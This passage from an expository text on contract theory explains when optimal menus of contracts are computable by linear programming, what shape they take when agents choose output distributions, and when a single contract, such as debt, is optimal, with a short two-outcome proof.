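Lotteries also make the best menu easier to compute. Alon and colleagues credit Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti's *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (2022) with reducing the problem to a linear program, even when types differ in both costs and outcome distributions. If the unknowns are the probability of each contract and that probability multiplied by each payment, the principal's profit and all the incentive constraints are linear. Without lotteries, each probability would have to be 0 or 1, and the principal would again have to search through the rules.

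### When the agent can choose any distribution

Some models become simpler when the agent has more actions. *Who and How?* (Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, 2025) lets the agent produce any distribution of output, at a cost that depends smoothly on the distribution and on his type. Its menus recommend a distribution for every combination of true and reported type, including those in which the agent has lied. This gives an exact test for incentive compatibility, which includes a general version of the integral condition for private costs.

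The best menu then depends on whether variable output is cheaper or more expensive to produce than steady output. If variable output is more expensive and the agent is risk neutral, each contract sets an output target and pays a bonus for reaching it. The agent is certain to hit his target, so the principal would notice any other choice of effort, and the agent earns a rent only because his type is private.

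If variable output is less costly to produce, the agent produces only the highest and lowest outputs. Under further conditions, the best menu needs only two contracts. Less productive types take a fixed wage and produce the lowest output, while more productive types take a contract with a bonus paid only for the highest output.

### When one contract is enough

Firms and governments rarely offer the long menus that theory often recommends. Gottlieb and Moreira (2021), in *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, give conditions under which the best menu contains a single contract. The agent must be risk neutral and have limited liability, and every type must have a zero-cost action. His private information about costs and outcome distributions can take any form. The main condition, multiplicative separability, is that a change in effort always shifts probability between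 outcomes in the same proportions, whatever the agent's type, so that only the size of the shift can vary.

This condition always holds with two outcomes, and the argument is then short. Suppose success is worth $r$ more than failure to the principal, and each contract on her menu has a base payment $w$ and a bonus $b$ for success. She keeps only the contract with the largest bonus, $b^*$, and its base payment, $w^*$. (Assume that $b^*$ is at most $r$. If it is larger, a single contract with a bonus of $r$ does at least as well as the menu.) Take a type who used to choose $w$ and $b$ and succeed with probability $q$. His bonus is now at least as large, so he succeeds with some probability $q^* \geq q$. Apart from the value of failure, the principal's profit from him is

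$$(r - b^*)\,q^* - w^* \;\geq\; r\,q - (w^* + b^* q) \;\geq\; r\,q - (w + b\,q) .$$

The last step holds because the agent chose the contract from the full menu that paid him most for his effort, so $w + b\,q$ was at least $w^* + b^* q$. With the other contracts removed, he therefore works at least as hard and would earn no more for his old effort. Limited liability ensures that every type still accepts.

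Gottlieb and Moreira also show that offering a single contract is usually still optimal when the condition nearly holds. If, in addition, better outcomes are stronger evidence of effort and the principal's share must never fall as output rises, the best contract is debt. The principal takes all output up to a fixed amount, and the agent keeps the rest. According to Castro-Pires and colleagues, a 2021 paper by Castro-Pires and Moreira extends the single-contract result to risk-averse agents with limited liability.

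The brand's original problem does not satisfy the condition. Raising effort from 0 to 1 shifts probability from the worthless outcome to the one worth 10, and raising it from 1 to 3 shifts probability from the outcome worth 10 to the one worth 30. The best single contract pays 4 for the outcome worth 10 and 8 for the outcome worth 30. It earns the brand 10, while the best menu earns 11. Alon and colleagues construct three-outcome problems of this kind in which the best menu without lotteries needs about half as many contracts as there are actions.
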